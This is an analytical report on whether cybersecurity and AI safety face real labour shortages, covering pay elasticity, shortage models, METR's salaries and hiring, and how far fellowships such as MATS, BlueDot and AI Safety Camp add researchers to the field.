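ISC2's explanation for not publishing a gap in 2025 is incomplete. ISC2 says respondents had already put skills first in 2024, yet it published a gap that year. A gap can still be calculated when respondents rank skills above numbers, and ISC2 kept asking about staffing levels. Fewer respondents reported a shortage in 2025, so the old method might well have given a smaller gap, unless a fall in the workforce had offset the change. ISC2 did not mention its critics when it gave its reasons, and there is no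 evidence that they influenced it.

Dropping the figure removed a misleading number, but the new emphasis on skills does not show where the problem is worst, because 95 per cent of respondents reported at least one skills need. A certification body may also have an interest in emphasising a lack of skills, since it can offer to fix it.

By early December 2026, ISC2 had not published a workforce study for the year, though one may still appear, since the 2025 edition came out on 4 December. Its other work in 2026 has concerned skills and job descriptions. ISC2's *Security Training Trends* (2026) reports which skills employers are trying to build through training, with AI at the top on 47 per cent. Poireault's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) reports that in October ISC2 launched a coalition of employers, standards bodies and others to write guidance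 on describing and filling jobs that combine AI and cybersecurity. Scott Beale, who became chief executive in December 2025, told Poireault that hiring needs in this area remain uncertain, and that a bank and a hospital still describe the same jobs very differently. ISC2 is also preparing an AI security certification, which it could sell to people who want to fill any AI security gap it later reports.

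### Five questions to ask of a claimed shortage

The disputes over ISC2's figure suggest what to ask when somebody claims that a field lacks people.

1. Whom did the researchers ask? Staff who feel overworked, managers who can hire and finance directors will give different numbers for the same team.
2. What do they need the people for? "Properly secure" has no fixed meaning, and a need without a stated task can be any size.
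3. At what wage? Mann saw a security post advertised at $300,000, and the company then offered him $162,000. A post that stays empty on those terms is weak evidence that qualified people are scarce.
4. With what budget? An employer may have funded the posts, or a manager may only wish for them.
5. Who gains if people believe the claim? The answer does not settle whether the claim is true, but it shows which assumptions to check first.

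80,000 Hours makes a broad claim of this kind. It argues that very few people work on the most serious risks from advanced AI, based on its estimate of a few thousand people and a comparison with the Nature Conservancy. It did not ask employers how many more people they need.

AI safety needs people to prevent a catastrophe, but neither that goal nor the size of a conservation charity's staff shows how many. The field might need 5,000 people or 50,000, depending on how hard the technical problems prove to be and how many researchers can usefully work on them at once.

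The comparison does not involve a wage or a budget. 80,000 Hours' own job board provides some evidence of funded demand elsewhere. It carried 3,654 AI safety and security posts in three years, or about 1,200 a year, which is a lot for a field of a few thousand people. But the count does not show how long the posts stayed open, how many qualified people applied or how many were duplicates.

80,000 Hours advises people to take up careers in this work, so it has a reason to see the field as too small. Its advice is free, so this interest is weaker than that of a company selling courses. It is more likely to err because it values the work highly and so concludes too easily that if more people would help, more people can find jobs.

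Its claim holds up as a judgement about priorities, and a donor could reasonably act on it by funding new posts. But it is not evidence of a shortage in the economic sense. Establishing one would require asking the field's employers how many funded posts had stood empty for three months or more, what they paid, and how many of the applicants they rejected could have done the work.

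## What higher pay does to supply

When employers cannot find enough workers at the going wage, raising pay enlarges the field, but this takes years. Until then, most of the extra money goes to people who already work in it.

### Pay first, numbers later

Suppose governments and AI companies suddenly want twice as many people who can test advanced models. Learning the work takes months or years, so at first employers can fill new posts only by outbidding each other for people who already have the skills, and pay jumps. The higher pay attracts students and engineers from neighbouring fields. As they finish training, pay stops rising and may fall part of the way back.

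Supply elasticity measures how strongly the number of workers responds. It is the percentage change in the number of workers that follows a one per cent change in pay, so

change in workers (%) = elasticity × change in pay (%)

Suppose pay rises by 30 per cent in a field of 1,000 people, and take two invented elasticities. If the short-run elasticity, over the first year or so, is 0.2, the workforce grows by 0.2 × 30, or 6 per cent, which is 60 people. If the long-run elasticity, once newcomers have had time to train, is 2, the workforce grows by 60 per cent, or 600 people. A funder who wanted 20 per cent more people would have to double everyone's pay to get them within a year, but could raise pay by only 10 per cent if it were willing to wait for newcomers to train.

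### RAND's forecast for cybersecurity

Demand for cybersecurity workers in the United States jumped after 2007, when hackers attacked Estonia and intruders, apparently Chinese, got into Pentagon computers. *Hackers Wanted* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014), a RAND study, examined whether the scarcity that followed called for drastic government action. It drew on earlier reports, the economics of labour markets, and interviews with people at five government organisations, five educational institutions, two security companies and a defence firm, plus one outside expert.

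The employers had the most trouble hiring from roughly the top 1 to 5 per cent of the profession. These people could find intruders hiding in a network or software flaws that nobody had noticed. They could often earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, and most were in their thirties, because pay at that level also required skills such as management. Large organisations coped by training their own staff, but smaller ones feared, rightly in RAND's view, that anyone they trained at great expense would leave.

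RAND described the problem as growing difficulty in hiring at wages that employers considered reasonable. This is a weaker claim than saying that too few people existed at any wage. Fourteen interviews can show where employers felt the difficulty, but the 1 to 5 per cent figure is an impression rather than a measurement.

Libicki and colleagues advised the government to rely mainly on the market and on programmes it already ran. Universities were already teaching more cybersecurity students, and higher pay would attract more. Drastic steps taken in 2014 would not produce results for five to ten years, and by then safer technology might have reduced the demand. Pushing people into the profession could leave the country with too many narrowly trained specialists who were needed in other work. The study's economic analysis predicted that the workforce would grow and that pay would rise more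 slowly, or fall a little, while staying above its 2007 level.

Employment and pay have since moved much as they expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of information security analysts at about 83,000 in 2014 and about 183,000 in 2024. Their median pay rose 40 per cent, from about $89,000 to about $125,000, but consumer prices rose by about a third, so real pay grew by only around 6 per cent. Since employment more than doubled with so little real growth in pay, long-run supply must be fairly responsive. These figures do not give its elasticity, though, because universities also opened new courses in those years, which bring in people at any level of pay.

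The fear of training too many people looks more reasonable now than it may have in 2014. By 2024, the end of RAND's five-to-ten-year forecast, ISC2's estimate of the American workforce was falling, and experienced people such as Eric Mann were spending months looking for work. Tight budgets explain at least part of that, and safer technology does not seem to have played the role RAND imagined. Median pay also can't be used to check the forecast for the top few per cent, where it matters most. Adverts for AI security engineers rose sharply in 2026 while those for the whole profession fell, so pay for scarce specialists may have moved differently from the median.

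### Shortages that last while pay rises

If demand keeps rising instead of jumping once, a shortage can last for years even though every employer keeps raising pay. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, applied this idea to complaints after the Second World War that America had too few engineers and scientists. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, modeled several connected markets, but a single market is enough to show how it works.

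Let X be the number of unfilled posts and p the level of pay. Employers raise pay faster when more posts are empty:

dp/dt = k × X

Meanwhile, demand at any given level of pay grows by e posts a year. Each extra $1,000 of pay brings in a workers and leads employers to give up b posts, so the shortage changes by

dX/dt = e − (a + b) × k × X

The shortage starts at zero and grows until the two terms on the right cancel out. From then on it stays at

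X = e / (k × (a + b))

Suppose demand grows by 100 posts a year, an extra $1,000 of pay brings in 30 workers and removes 10 posts, and employers raise pay by $25 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage then settles at 100 posts, while pay rises by $2,500 a year and stays $2,500 below the level that would fill every post. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would halve to 50 posts, but pay would still rise by $2,500 a year. Arrow proved more generally that, in the long run, how fast pay rises depends on supply and demand and not on how quickly employers react.

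In his full model, pay also rises in markets where demand has not grown, because workers there can leave for markets where it has. A safety institute may therefore have to pay more just to keep its current researchers when AI companies are hiring similar people.

On this account, a shortage should raise pay, so claims of a shortage can be checked against pay data. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Kuehn and Salzman (2018) note that alarm about a shortage of engineers peaked after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but economists who looked at wages, employment and graduates found little sign of a classic shortage. In Kuehn and Salzman's own figures, median pay hardly grew in most engineering occupations from 2005 to 2014.

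Petroleum engineers were the main exception. Employers hired many more of them and starting salaries jumped. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, found that the number of petroleum engineering graduates from American universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, growth of about 15 per cent a year, and that almost all the extra graduates were American students. Supply can therefore respond strongly to pay over a decade, even in a narrow specialism.

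### Students who arrive too late

Slow training can also make a field swing between shortage and surplus. Freeman described this cycle in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). High starting salaries attract many students. When they graduate four years later, salaries fall and fewer students enrol, so four years after that employers are short of engineers again.

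An invented example shows the size of the swings. At a starting salary of $100,000, employers hire 1,000 graduates a year and universities produce 1,000. For each extra $1,000 of salary, employers want 10 fewer graduates and 8 more students enrol. Demand then rises by 360 graduates a year at any given salary.

| Years after the jump in demand | Graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $136,000 |
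| 4 | 1,288 | $107,000 |
| 8 | 1,058 | $130,000 |
| 12 | 1,242 | $112,000 |
| Eventually | 1,160 | $120,000 |

The swings shrink each time, but people who graduate in year 4 earn $29,000 less than the salary that attracted them. If students had foreseen that salaries would settle at $120,000, 1,160 would have enrolled in year 0, and the market would have reached its final state in four years, without a glut.

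In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) used American data to test whether students look ahead. They found that enrolment responded strongly to career prospects in engineering, and that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the data reasonably well. Such forecasting makes supply less volatile than in Freeman's model. A discussion of their work published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that the model may suit doctorates less well, because training takes much longer and people can move between several kinds of degree.

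Recruiting people who are already trained shortens the cycle. According to a later National Academies appendix, since the United States allowed more temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to add engineers within a year, so pay swings less.

AI safety can draw on a similar reserve, because most of its junior technical skills are ordinary machine learning and software skills. This reserve includes the 1,121 experts whom Schons and colleagues estimated to be at IT consultancies. The short-run elasticity for junior staff may therefore be well above the 0.2 used in the illustration. It is probably lower for senior researchers, who choose the problems and supervise the others, because people cannot quickly gain ten years of research experience in response to higher pay.

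### When research money turns into salaries

A government or foundation that funds more research runs into the same delay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of researchers responds little to pay. Using survey data on American wages, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research spending may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

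The comparison between occupations makes a general rise in pay a less likely explanation. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports that Goolsbee found the increase among aeronautical, electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers, but not among mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work.

Elasticity determines how a larger budget divides between pay and people. For small changes, the percentage rise in the total wage bill is the rise in pay plus the rise in numbers, and the rise in numbers is the elasticity times the rise in pay. The share that goes into higher pay is therefore

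1 / (1 + elasticity)

If all employers together spend 10 per cent more and the elasticity of labour supply is 0.2, pay rises by 8.3 per cent and the workforce by 1.7 per cent, so 83 per cent of the extra spending goes to higher pay. At an elasticity of 2, pay rises by 3.3 per cent and the workforce by 6.7 per cent.

The formula applies to all employers of a given kind of worker combined. A foundation that spends a few million dollars on junior AI safety researchers hardly affects their pay, because AI companies and the rest of the software industry set it. If the same foundation competes for the few dozen people who can lead an alignment team, much of its money may go to raising their salaries.

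Some of the spending on higher pay is useful because it attracts new students to the field, but only if universities have room for them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that research subsidies do little when the education system fails to produce more scientists.

Another danger, seen in biomedical research, is that funding levels off after a rapid rise. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then let it level off. Research grants pay for doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), so a rapid rise in grants creates training places at once, but the trainees look for permanent jobs years later, when the budget may have stopped growing. Michael Teitelbaum, who has studied claims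 of scientist shortages, makes this argument about federal research money generally in Machine Design's *Finally, the truth about engineering jobs*.

The problem can arise even with a steady budget. A professor who supervises one doctoral student at a time, for six years each, trains five people in a 30-year career but vacates only one post. The other four need new posts or jobs outside universities. Forecasts of scarcity worsen the problem if students believe them. In the 1980s American officials predicted a shortage of scientists. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How and Why Government, Universities, and Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages*, the shortage never came, and unemployment among new technical PhDs rose sharply.

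### METR's hiring problem

One AI safety employer, the model-testing group METR, has reported something close to what economists mean by a shortage. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (August 2026) relays a Business Insider report that METR had 35 staff and offered up to $503,000 a year. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the group could raise the money to become many times larger but was held back by a lack of people.

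This is better evidence than ISC2's workforce gap because Barnes was describing posts that METR could pay for, but it is still one employer's account. Dawson, Rizoiu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Predicting Skill Shortages in Labor Markets* that employers sometimes report a shortage when the real cause is their own pay, working conditions or location. The $503,000 was the top of the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advert for a research post that required on-site work in Berkeley, California. The advert stayed up for at least 77 days, but this doesn't prove that a particular post was vacant for that long.

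METR's offers have gone up a lot. An earlier, undated METR advert offered a research scientist $158,000 to $365,000. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile blog post from September 2026, quoted a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberattack investigator. The jobs differ, so the ranges do not measure a pay rise exactly. But METR still cannot hire enough people, and Arrow's model predicts this combination of rising offers and continued shortage when demand keeps growing.

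It is harder to judge whether $503,000 is the going rate. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs on its careers page. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that pay was close to the labs' but came without stock. That difference can be very large for the most sought-after people. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that OpenAI had offered some staff over $20 million in extra equity to stay.

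| Employer and post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, salaries that Transformer found advertised | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| METR, research scientist, undated | $158,000 to $365,000 |
| METR, technical staff, March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| METR, cyberattack investigator, September 2026 | $402,048 to $578,583 |
| OpenAI, some top researchers, 2025 | More than $10 million |

So METR may be paying the market rate for ordinary engineers but far below it for the few people the companies want most. If so, it faces a shortage of ordinary engineers and cannot match what the companies pay the most sought-after people. A count of its offers and refusals at each level would show which problem it has there.

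Raising pay further to attract new people also costs more than their salaries if existing staff get raises to match. Suppose METR's 35 staff earned $400,000 on average, and five more people would join only for $500,000. The new salaries would cost $2.5 million a year and matching raises for everyone else another $3.5 million, so each additional person would in effect cost $1.2 million a year. An organisation with plenty of money to hire at its present salaries can therefore still reasonably say that a shortage of people limits its hiring.

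Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that he would be very happy if the field grew tenfold. Higher pay alone is unlikely to achieve that, because pay would have to more than triple even if the long-run elasticity of supply were 2. Growth on that scale requires more people to be willing to join at current pay, because they have learned the skills or come to see the work as more important. Painter expects clear regulation to have some of this effect on company staff.

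### Adding people and moving them

A single employer can grow quickly by raising pay even when the field as a whole cannot grow. For example, an AI company with 100 safety researchers in a field of 500 might raise pay by 30 per cent and hire 40 people from universities and non-profits. Supply looks elastic to the company because its team has grown by 40 per cent, but the field still has 500 people. If the other employers raise their pay to win staff back, the field as a whole spends more on salaries for the same amount of work.

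Much of the competition between the leading AI companies is of this kind. Nolan reported that, according to the investment firm SignalFire, engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. The figures cover engineers of all sorts, and pay was not the only attraction. Anthropic's staff also cited autonomy, and its commitment to safety drew some of them. Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety when he left for Anthropic in 2024, changed employer but stayed in the field.

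Some methods of keeping staff reduce the amount of work done. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces clauses that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, while paying them their normal salary. If 20 safety researchers a year each sat out nine months, the field would lose 15 FTE, although a headcount might still include all of them.

Job moves change the size of the field when people enter or leave safety work, as when an engineer moves from a product team to a safety team. Moves can also weaken particular kinds of work without changing the total. METR takes no money from the leading AI companies so that it can judge their models independently. If an evaluator leaves METR for one of those companies, the number of safety researchers stays the same, but fewer of them can contradict the company in public.

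The same test applies to METR's own hiring. In an online discussion, a METR employee thought that only two or three of its staff had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining, which would mean that METR had mostly enlarged the field. Another participant recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, doing projects or looking for them. Both could be right, because people on the fringes of the field may have been waiting for a paid job in it. To learn what higher salaries achieve, a funder should ask recruits what they would otherwise be doing, as well as counting them.

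### Governments with fixed pay scales

Public bodies usually cannot raise pay to compete for staff. When a law or pay scale fixes the salary, a shortage lasts until pay elsewhere falls, the rules change or the employer lowers its standards. The AI Office's highest advertised salary was $120,000, and the lowest salary in METR's March 2026 advert was 2.4 times as high. METR is a charity, so companies that offer stock are not the only employers outbidding the AI Office.

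Every rise in company pay widens the pay gap between companies and institutes. If an institute pays $100,000 and a company pays $200,000 for similar work, the institute pays half as much. If the company then raises pay by 30 per cent, the institute pays 38 per cent as much, though its own jobs have not changed.

According to RAND's analysis of American agencies, a pay ceiling tends to exclude the most experienced candidates first, because more skilled people generally want higher pay. So agencies hire younger people and train them, for up to three years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. Trained staff are then worth more to private employers. RAND cites a press report of one NSA employee who got a 45 per cent raise by moving to a large contractor. If someone trains for three years and leaves after five, the agency gets two years of full work for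 five years' salary. If that person stays three more years, it gets five years of full work for eight years' salary.

Government jobs offer benefits besides salary, including stability, public service and, at the NSA, the chance to do work that would be illegal for anyone else. Regulators and testing institutes also have attractions of their own. Examiners at the AI Office, for example, can demand documents that no outside researcher could get. These advantages help explain why some people accept lower pay, but they do not grow when companies raise salaries.

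Governments can also relax their pay scales. The NSA could pay computer scientists and engineers special rates, which RAND put at 44 per cent above the normal salary at a junior grade and 24 per cent above it at a more senior one. The larger percentage supplement went to junior staff, who are easiest to replace, although agencies struggled most to hire at the top. Libicki and colleagues recommended letting all federal agencies waive hiring rules for talented cybersecurity staff, as the NSA could. Paying a model evaluator more than their manager would upset the usual hierarchy, but the US government already has separate pay scales for doctors and professors.

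## What training programmes add

Training can enlarge a field at the salaries employers already pay. But a programme cannot count all its alumni as additions, because some drop out, some take other jobs, and some would have joined the field anyway. A funder can put all of this into one calculation:

people added = places × completion × entry × additionality

Completion is the share of participants who finish, and entry is the share of finishers who go on to work in the field. Additionality is the share of those entrants who would not have entered without the programme. If 80 per cent of finishers enter the field and 60 per cent of finishers would have entered anyway, the programme accounts for 20 of the 80 percentage points, so its additionality is 25 per cent.

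According to Ryan Kidd, each additional fellow at MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, costs $40,800, and 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. If a funder pays $4.08 million for 100 places and we assume that 95 fellows finish, 76 would enter the field at that rate.

| Additionality | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | $54,000 |
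| 50% | 38 | $107,000 |
| 25% | 19 | $215,000 |
| 10% | About 8 | $537,000 |

Training is good value on the estimates at the top of the table, but on those at the bottom, adding one person costs more than METR's highest advertised salary for technical staff. Better records could establish the first three terms of the calculation, but no AI safety programme has measured the fourth.

The calculation leaves out how much sooner people enter the field. Kidd says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to reach people who would never have come. Suppose additionality is 25 per cent, so 19 of the 76 entrants would not otherwise have joined the field, and the other 57 arrive six months earlier than they would have. Over ten years, the 19 contribute 190 years of work and the early arrivals add 28.5, about an eighth of the total. If only the next three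 years matter, because advanced AI will arrive soon, the 19 contribute 57 years of work and the early arrivals still add 28.5, a third of the total.

It also ignores the people the entrants displace. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer could not have hired somebody equally good. If an institute has one post and five suitable applicants, training a sixth adds nobody. She found no programme that had published evidence on this. The closest was 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

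### From free courses to paid residencies

Most people start with an introductory course. BlueDot's courses teach the main arguments and problems of AI safety to large numbers of people. ML4Good runs short bootcamps with more coding, which cost about €30,000 each for around 20 participants, or about €1,500 a place. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, teaches engineers the technical skills that research programmes expect, and publishes its whole curriculum for people who do not get a place.

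Research fellowships come next. A MATS fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, who is usually a researcher at an AI company or a safety institute. The summer 2026 programme offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026 (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*). *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists several similar schemes, including the ten-week ERA fellowship in Cambridge and LASR Labs, where small teams take a project through to publication in 13 weeks.

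These programmes produce research as well as researchers, so it's a little unfair to count their whole cost as recruitment spending. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers. Anthropic, which runs its own fellowship, describes a project in which fellows trained a model on number sequences written by another model that liked owls. The trained model picked up the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

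Company fellowships also work as long job interviews. Anthropic's lasts four months and, by an estimate Larkin quotes, accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. More than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined the company full time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial page. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers and engineers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Hiring fellows gives a company good staff, but someone accepted at a rate of 1.6 per cent might well have got a safety job without the fellowship.

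Schemes for experienced people are newer and much smaller. M3, which Larkin added to her list in November 2026, is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. The MATS Residency pays up to 30 researchers a year $155,000 to $285,000 annually to pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months. The salary is several times the cost of a fellowship place, but residents do research from the first month and can go on to supervise others, which matters because mentors are scarce. Experienced people may also be less likely to join the field without a scheme. A student who has read about AI risk for two years will probably enter the field anyway, while a bank's head of security is unlikely to move into protecting model weights unless somebody makes the move easy. These schemes are too new for anyone to know whether that is right.

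### Where two thousand fellows go

Thomas-Walters reports that Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS is somewhat less selective. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for the summer of 2026 received offers, or 5.7 per cent.

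If 80 per cent of 2,250 fellows entered AI safety, the field would gain 1,800 people in a year, three times the 604 technical FTE on McAleese's list. Even if the field already has 3,000 people, it would grow by 60 per cent. But McAleese's technical count has grown by at most about 40 per cent a year. At that rate the listed organisations would add about 240 people, so they could take only one fellow in nine if they hired nobody else. They also replace people who leave, and the large companies hire safety staff whom the list misses, but there would have to be more than 1,500 of those jobs to make up the difference.

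The total of 2,250 counts some people more than once. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that 72 (11 per cent) did another fellowship afterwards. Counting each person once would therefore remove about a tenth of the total.

Some fellows return to their earlier work after the programme. Among the former MATS fellows who described their work in 2024, one had gone back to a doctorate and was trying to build it around an idea from the programme, and another was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. The doctoral student may join a safety organisation in three years, so next year's headcount will not include all of this year's fellows.

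A third group does safety research independently, so a count based on employers would miss them. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78 per cent of respondents worked on alignment, 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent as independent researchers. Independent researchers often live on short grants. One respondent found this too stressful and had spent years applying for safety jobs.

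Clay also estimates that around 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety, but describes this figure as rough. He judged their LinkedIn profiles quickly, with help from AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have changed careers have less reason to mention it. He thought that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

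The 80 per cent figure comes mainly from well-known programmes in earlier years, when there were far fewer graduates. Nobody has shown that it holds for the whole class of 2026, which probably includes many people from short or remote programmes who never meant to change jobs. A funder should check whether the figure applies to a new programme before using it.

### What alumni can and cannot tell a funder

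The simplest way to estimate additionality is to ask alumni what they would have done otherwise. MATS asked its first four cohorts in 2024, and 72 of about 156 participants (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 56 said they worked on alignment. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share of all participants working on alignment would be 36 per cent, and if all of them had stayed it would be 90 per cent. MATS said it was also looking up where each person worked, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

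A later survey has a similar weakness. MATS received 123 replies in 2025 and warned that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. It advised treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

Even if everyone responded, a survey could not establish whether a programme brought people into the field, because people do not know what they would have done without it. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure combines two very different degrees of confidence, and it is about papers and blog posts. Someone who was certain to enter the field anyway could truthfully say that the paper they wrote with a MATS mentor would not otherwise exist.

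Thirty per cent of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suggests that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. The answer is better evidence about the need for the stipend than about the effect of the programme. It implies that MATS could have admitted those people without paying them ($4,800 a month in 2023), but they might still have needed a mentor, whom they could not have got with money alone.

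Selection makes it harder to tell what a programme adds. MATS scores applicants on their theory of change, meaning their account of how their work would reduce the risks from AI. In a MATS analysis, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and only 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. Choosing committed people makes sense for a programme that wants its alumni to stay in the field, but a high share of them would have stayed without the programme.

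BlueDot had better data than most programmes because it knew what its students had planned before they started. Of 342 people on its 2022 course, 18 already worked on AI safety, and 123 did about two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not have entered without the course. If the course only sped up the 85, its additionality is at most 19 per cent, but it is higher if some of them would never have acted on their plans. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have changed direction without BlueDot.

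AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, tried to go beyond self-reports by examining the publications of 101 participants in three online camps. They also surveyed alumni of all the camps.

| Evidence that the camp added a researcher | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Published on AI after the camp and never before | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
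| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Said that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 who replied (16.7%) |
| The same, assuming that nobody who failed to reply would have agreed | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

Holton settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Since a camp of about 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, his middle estimates came to $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher added. The camp's organisers commissioned the work and Arb's directors had attended the camp, but the published result includes the unfavourable figure of 1.6 per cent. The second row is the weak point because it identifies people who seem to have changed direction but does not show what they would have done if the camp had turned them down.

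The estimate also looks low beside the MATS figures partly because the camp comes earlier in a career. One former participant described leaving a job, joining the camp while taking BlueDot's course, attending two MATS programmes and then living on research grants. If the camp, BlueDot, MATS and the grantmaker each counted this person as someone they had added, together they would count four people instead of one, and each would report only its own share of the cost.

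### Applicants who just missed

Selective programmes already have lists of applicants who nearly got in, which they could use to better estimate their effect. Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two had given the response rate of the survey behind their claims. She proposes comparing the careers of applicants just above the cut-off with those of applicants just below it. If the two groups are equally able and committed, any difference in how many work on AI safety 18 months later comes from the programme.

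The full version of the method, a regression discontinuity design, plots the outcome against the application score and looks for a jump at the cut-off. It assumes that scores near the cut-off are partly luck, which is probably true. A senior researcher who reviewed past ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers found that the two who had done best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

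MATS could make a rough estimate of additionality now by comparing the people it accepted with those on its waiting list. In the summer of 2026 it made 126 offers and put another 63 people on the waiting list. If 80 per cent of those with offers and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list worked in the field after 18 months, the difference would be 20 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14. Additionality, which is the difference divided by the 80 per cent, could then be anything from 8 to 43 per cent. Three cohorts of the same size, which MATS now recruits in a year, would narrow the range to between 15 and 35 per cent, which is still wide but would rule out the top and bottom rows of the cost table.

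Three things complicate the comparison. People MATS rejects apply to other fellowships, so the study would measure only what MATS adds beyond those. That is what a donor deciding whether to expand MATS needs to know, but a donor who funds the whole system would get too low an estimate of its effect. The waiting list may also shrink if some people on it receive places later. Finally, each MATS mentor ranks applicants separately, so there are many cut-offs with few people near each one.

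An ML4Good organiser replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off does not measure its effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She is probably right that they would have entered the field anyway, which is what a headcount measures, but the programme may still increase what they achieve there. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the evaluation company he runs, would not exist without MATS. If that is true, one such case could outweigh a cohort of ordinary placements.

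Kidd opposed a stronger test, in which MATS would choose its fellows by lottery from the best applicants. He argued that only a few years may remain before AI reaches human level, that weaker fellows would waste the time of volunteer mentors, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. These are serious objections, but none of them applies to looking up past applicants. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds MATS, had investigated the programme's impact in detail but never published the results. Soon after the audit, ML4Good published its response rate and its cost per outcome, and said it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

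### Security degrees, scholarships and apprenticeships

Cybersecurity programmes train far more people, mostly in universities. According to NCSES, American institutions awarded about 25,000 degrees and certificates in the main security subject in 2022, up from about 6,700 in 2012. Total awards across all 26 subjects that can lead to security work doubled over the same period to nearly 259,000.

NCSES concluded that the country may not lack new workers. People it interviewed described few openings for beginners and said that employers often asked for experience in another computing job and a certificate on top of a degree. The number of information security analysts grew quickly between 2014 and 2024, by about 10,000 a year, but universities were producing more graduates than that. This does not prove that there is a surplus of graduates, because employers also hire to replace people who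 leave, and some graduates go into related jobs.

It is also unclear how many workers the extra graduates add. Only 46 per cent of graduates in the nine occupations that NCSES linked to security had a degree closely related to their work, so many people evidently enter by other routes. A student who chooses a new security degree over computer science may end up in the same job either way, in which case the new degree increases the number of security degrees awarded without adding to the workforce.

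Evaluations of public spending on security education tend to measure only the courses offered. Mero, Pepsin and Kreider (2025), in *Assessing the Maturity of Cybersecurity Education in Virginia*, scored 15 public universities from 0, for no security courses, to 10, for several doctoral degrees. The average rose from 3.14 to 4.53 between 2016 and 2024, during which the state began a large investment. Two universities, Virginia and William and Mary, account for 11 of the 18 points gained by the 14 universities scored in both years. The study has no comparison state and no data on graduates' jobs. Mero and colleagues say that little research measures whether such investments work.

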